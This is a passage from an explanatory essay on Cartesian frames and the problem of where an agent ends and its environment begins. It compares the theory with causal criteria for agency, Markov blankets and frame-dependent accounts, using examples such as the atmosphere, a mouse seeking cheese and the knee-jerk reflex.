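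A coalition may also have good reason to violate the standard of rationality that we apply to individuals. Suppose Alice values cake at 1 and pie at 0, and Bob values pie at 1 and cake at 0. They might both want the group to toss a fair coin, so that each has a chance of getting their favourite. But a group that prefers the toss to both cake and pie is not maximising expected utility over desserts, because an expected utility maximiser values the toss at the average of its values for cake and pie, which can't be higher than both.

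Alice and Bob could remove the conflict by tossing the coin once to choose a leader, and then maximising the leader's own expected utility. But this would often miss a good compromise. If both valued a third dessert at 0.9, each would prefer it to a coin toss for leader, which is worth only 0.5 to each. They would do better to keep bargaining as two agents than to adopt either one's goals as the group's. Ngo has yet to turn the idea into a mathematical theory that specifies how subagents bargain and which coalitions would last.

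## What decides where the agent ends and the environment begins

We decided who the agent was before building each frame so far. Jack's vote is on the agent's side of his frame because we put it there. The theory doesn't limit this choice, because any function that takes two arguments and returns a possible world is a Cartesian frame, whatever the arguments describe.

### The atmosphere as an agent

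Rohin Shah illustrates this with an example about the climate. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets in its environment either melt or don't:

| | ice melts | ice doesn't melt |
|---|---|---|
| **trap sunlight** | hot | neutral |
| **don't trap sunlight** | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can trap sunlight, which ensures that the world is at least neutral, or not trap it, which prevents the world from being hot. It does not control any property.

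Shah chose the example because it is unnatural, and he thinks we shouldn't model the atmosphere as an agent. But the matrix gives no reason not to. Suppose two housemates each have a heater, and their house is hot if both heaters are on, neutral if one is on and cool if neither is. Each housemate then has the same frame as the atmosphere. Describing the worlds in more detail doesn't help either. If each world specifies separately whether sunlight is trapped and whether the ice melts, the atmosphere controls whether sunlight is trapped, just as Jack controls his own vote.

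Taking the dual turns the ice sheets into an agent, as it did with the weather in the umbrella example. Other formal definitions of agents have the same symmetry. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) uses one from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from rewards. In this definition, an agent is a rule, possibly random, that takes the history of an interaction and produces the next action, while an environment is a rule that takes the history and produces the next observation. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every environment into an agent.

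The theory also assumes that an agent can freely choose any of its options, so Shah concludes that we can't apply it directly to deterministic physical laws. Under such laws, only one cell's outcome in a matrix was ever going to happen. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) discusses the philosopher Helen Steward's view that agency is incompatible with determinism, even in the simplest animals that have it. If she is right and the laws of physics are deterministic, no frame describes a real agent.

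Shah's interpretation avoids this dispute by taking a frame to model what agency looks like "from the inside". Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has to consider both rows of her matrix, even if the state of her brain already determines which one she will pick. This explains why her matrix has two rows, but not why the atmosphere, which doesn't consider anything, can have two rows in its matrix.

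### Comparing boundaries instead of finding them

Neither Garrabrant nor Shah claims that the theory can find agents, and Shah warns readers not to expect a method for finding the agents within a neural network. They treat a frame as one of many points of view on the same possible worlds. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about learning agents. Each agent divides up the variables in its own way, and its environment can include other agents as well as wind and gravity.

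Shah thinks Cartesian frames are useful because they let us compare different boundaries exactly. People working on AI safety had long discussed where to draw the boundary around an agent, but he knew of no good formal account. The comparisons work even if nobody would call what is on either side of the boundary an agent. In the detailed version of the climate example, the atmosphere and the ice sheets together have a frame with four options and one environment, and the atmosphere is a multiplicative subagent of that pair.

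Garrabrant wanted this generality. In his AXRP interview with Filan, he explained how he would define subagents in his later theory of finite factored sets. Let C represent a smaller agent's choices and D a larger agent's. C is a subagent of D if D screens off C from the world, meaning that once we know D, we learn nothing more about the world from C. For example, a team's private discussions affect the world only through what the team then does.

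This condition stays the same if C and the world are swapped. Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would break the symmetry. Garrabrant replied that it could, but that he had no good reason to want such a restriction, because he was trying to avoid having to choose what counts as an agent.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that frames don't find boundaries, since Garrabrant didn't design them to do that. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular company or machine is an agent.

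### An objection from physics

A reader of Garrabrant's first post on the theory raised a problem with the possible worlds. If every combination of an agent option and an environment option leads to a different world, each world just records the two choices, and the reader considered such a frame boring. In an interesting frame, different combinations sometimes lead to the same world, as when either of two players can destroy the Earth. But the reader argued that the microscopic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. The worlds in an interesting frame must therefore be coarse descriptions, and someone has to choose what they leave out.

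The objection doesn't depend on whether physical laws merge states. Garrabrant often treats a possible world as a complete history. If two options differ physically at any moment, the histories that contain them also differ, even if the laws later erase every trace of the difference.

The problem is serious for observation. The person who sees the weather before she leaves can choose "always umbrella" or "umbrella only if it rains", and in the rain both options lead to the same world, ur. If the worlds also recorded the plan in her head, the two options would lead to different worlds, and she would no longer count as observing the weather. More generally, suppose no world appears twice in a matrix and the agent has at least two options. To observe the weather, the agent would need an option that acts like one row when it rains and like another when it is sunny. That option would share worlds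 with both rows, which is impossible because no two rows share a world. Such an agent can observe only properties that are certain to hold or certain not to.

Subagent relations are much less vulnerable. Jack's frame in the detailed vote is boring in the reader's sense, but he is still a subagent of the pair he forms with Kate and not of the pair formed by Kate and Luke. The tensor also rebuilds Jack and Kate's pair correctly from the detailed frames, but not from the coarse ones. The reader partly expected this, and guessed that Garrabrant put several frames on one set of worlds to model agents with subagents.

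Much of the theory depends on a prior choice of description, although nested agents don't require a coarse description. A criterion for agency could help us choose both the description and the boundary by showing which descriptions contain agents.

### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal criterion. Roughly, agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. In a Cartesian frame, meeting the criterion means that the agent would pick a different row if the worlds in the matrix changed. The frame alone isn't enough to test this, because it doesn't specify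 which row the agent picks.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the square it was aiming for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. There is cheese in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

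0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Suppose experimenters swap the two probabilities for the cheese and give the mouse time to learn the change. The mouse now succeeds with probability 0.3 if it aims right, so it starts to aim left. It would also change its aim if the cheese stayed where it was but the mouse slipped on the ice three times out of four.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. They pair each variable with a "mechanism", which specifies how it depends on the others. Experimenters vary one mechanism at a time, hold the rest fixed, and record what responds. The mouse's way of choosing responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese. To find out which matters for its own sake, the experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position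 only as a way to get cheese. The procedure therefore labels the cheese as the goal and the mouse's choice of direction as a decision. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies all decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always maximise expected utility.

A thermostat alone fails this test for being an agent, because it would go on working as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it do form an agent. This agent's boundary extends through time and can include people who finished their work before anyone switched the thermostat on. The atmosphere in Shah's example fails the test even with its history included, because nothing that shaped it would have responded to a change in how trapping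 sunlight affects the temperature.

Garrabrant has a similar idea of agency, which he described to Filan as "time travel". The future affects the past through the agent's model of it. For example, someone drives to the shop because they expect to eat later. Kenton and colleagues note that this matches their own account. The cheese comes after the mouse's choice, but changing where the cheese is likely to be changes how the mouse chooses.

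The criterion's main weakness is that its results depend on which variables the model contains, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If we leave out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. If we leave out the mouse's choice of direction, the procedure labels the position as a decision. They advise modellers to use variables that they know how to measure and change, but they have no procedure for choosing them. Modellers must still choose the variables before experiments can show which ones are decisions.

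The criterion allows agents inside agents. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that follows the critic's advice. In a detailed model, these are two agents. The critic aims to predict reward accurately, and the actor aims to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A coarser model contains a single agent that tries to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. But within either model, each decision belongs to only one agent, and they define no relation between the actor in the detailed model and the whole system in the coarser one. Cartesian frames do have a relation of this kind, the subagent relation, which connects an agent to a larger agent that contains it.

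The procedure also has trouble with teams. When a human and a robot share a goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, because it groups decisions by goal. It would also treat the two players of Hi-Lo as one agent if the model had a single variable for their common payoff. Cartesian frames distinguish each player from the pair.

### Markov blankets

Another proposal defines the boundary statistically. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* describes a Markov blanket as the set of states that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, the condition is

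p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

In words, once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. For a brain, the blanket consists of the sensory receptors and muscles. This independence is another form of screening off, with the same symmetry. The equation stays true if we swap μ and η, so it can separate two sides without showing which is the agent.

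Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for working with networks of probabilities. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later made them part of the free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by minimising a quantity that roughly measures how badly they predict their own sensations. Supporters of the theory expect blankets to mark real boundaries. *Multiscale integration*, for instance, credits them with "a principled account of what constitutes a system", and gives a cell's membrane as an example.

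Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) question this use in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, where they examine an influential 2013 simulation by Friston. He let particles interact in a fluid and recorded which ones affected which others electrochemically. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and then worked out their blanket. The result looks like a cell surrounded by a membrane, but Friston had to specify the inside before he could find the boundary. He also ignored the Newtonian forces between the particles, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a different network.

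Their own example is the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine fire and the leg kicks. The same neurons fire if the patient decides to kick. In a network of causes, the blanket of a variable contains its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. If the patient's motor command is the inside, the firing of the neurons is its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect, so the patient's blanket includes the hammer. It has to, because if we know the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes it less likely that the patient decided to kick.

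We could instead take the spinal neurons as the inside, but then the blanket includes a kick from another person, because the kick can also move the leg. Adding a tendon and a sensory nerve to the network between the hammer and the neurons would remove the hammer from the blanket. But then the boundary depends on how much detail we include, and we can always add a closer cause. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. The usefulness of Pearl blankets in statistics doesn't show that Friston blankets exist.

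The journal published 35 commentaries on *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but think it is too sharp, because there is a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) takes the criticism further and argues that even if we accept Friston blankets, they don't do what their supporters want. Spector and Graham (2022) come closest to the objection from physics when they complain that the free energy principle doesn't identify the variables, large-scale or small-scale, that we need to understand the brain.

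*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) addresses part of the problem with an algorithm that uses the behavior of small elements to label each one as part of an object, its boundary or its environment. The labels can change over time, and nobody has to pick out the inside by hand. However, someone still has to choose which elements to observe, and the algorithm detects physical objects in general, so finding a blanket isn't enough to show that there is an agent inside it.

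Markov blankets work well for describing agents inside agents. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes an organism as an almost endless series of blankets within blankets, and calls their boundaries "essentially relative and variable". *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) explains how several agents of the kind Friston's theory describes can form a larger one. The parts of their blankets through which they affect each other become internal to the group, and the parts that face outward connect the group to its environment. For example, when a midfielder calls to her striker, the call crosses her boundary but stays inside the team's, whereas her shot at goal crosses both.

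The striker's choice likewise moves from the environment to the agent when we switch from the midfielder's Cartesian frame to the team's. But the larger agent in the 2026 account consists of agents that interact, whereas Jack and Kate have a joint frame even if they never interact.

### Agency relative to a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no criterion can avoid such prior choices. They start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. To judge whether a system meets each of these four conditions, we have to make a choice that the system doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame. A Cartesian frame contains less, because it has a boundary and a set of outcomes but no goals and no standard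 for what counts as adapting.

In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person wields a stick, and we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. We can also draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and the best policy for the program may depend on which we choose. Kenton and colleagues found that whether something is the source of its own actions depends on the choice of causal variables.

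Goals are no easier to identify. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C behaves as if that were its goal, and we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless. Adaptation is also ambiguous. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if we count any change in output, but not if we count only changes to the rule itself.

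A Cartesian frame divides choices, rather than objects, between the agent and the environment, so the boundary need not follow the surface of a body or a tool. If we internalized whether Bohr's stick breaks, the agent would control whether it breaks, just as internalizing rain gave it control of the weather.

Abel and colleagues present their argument as purely philosophical, and they give no mathematical definition of a reference frame or rule for choosing one. They also describe the choices as arbitrary, but their examples don't establish this. They suggest that we might select frames by how well they help us predict or explain behaviour, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If this works, we will have a reason to prefer some frames to others. For example, treating a mouse as an agent that wants cheese helps us predict what it will do when the cheese moves, while treating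 a rock as an agent that wants to look like a rock doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency depend on perspective, so it can't be an objective feature of a system. But a property can depend on perspective and still be objective. The speed of a train, for example, depends on the reference frame, but everyone who measures it correctly in the same frame gets the same answer.

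The paper instead sorts systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and only systems in the highest class can have genuine agency. This criterion applies to systems that receive information from their environment through a sensor, so we have to know where a system ends before we can classify it.

Abel and colleagues' account allows agents inside agents, since one reference frame can have its boundary around a person and another around the person's whole team. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) asks whether agency in a system made of sub-agents belongs to the whole or to its components. If agency is relative to a reference frame, it can belong to both. But Abel and colleagues don't explain how an agent in one frame relates to an agent in another. Cartesian frames could supply that explanation, at least for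 boundaries and options.

If the boundary depends on a choice, who makes it? *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) warns that if a system needs an external agent to separate it from its surroundings, an infinite regress follows, since that agent would need a boundary too. The paper sets this problem aside by taking the distinction between system and environment as given, and tries to explain how a system can initiate its own actions.

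The regress is a problem if an agent exists only because someone has drawn a line around it, but Cartesian frames don't require that assumption. Given a set of possible worlds, every function from A × E to those worlds is a frame, and the subagent relations between frames hold, whether or not anyone considers them. A modeller only chooses which frames to study, and evidence such as how the mouse responds when the cheese moves can guide that choice.
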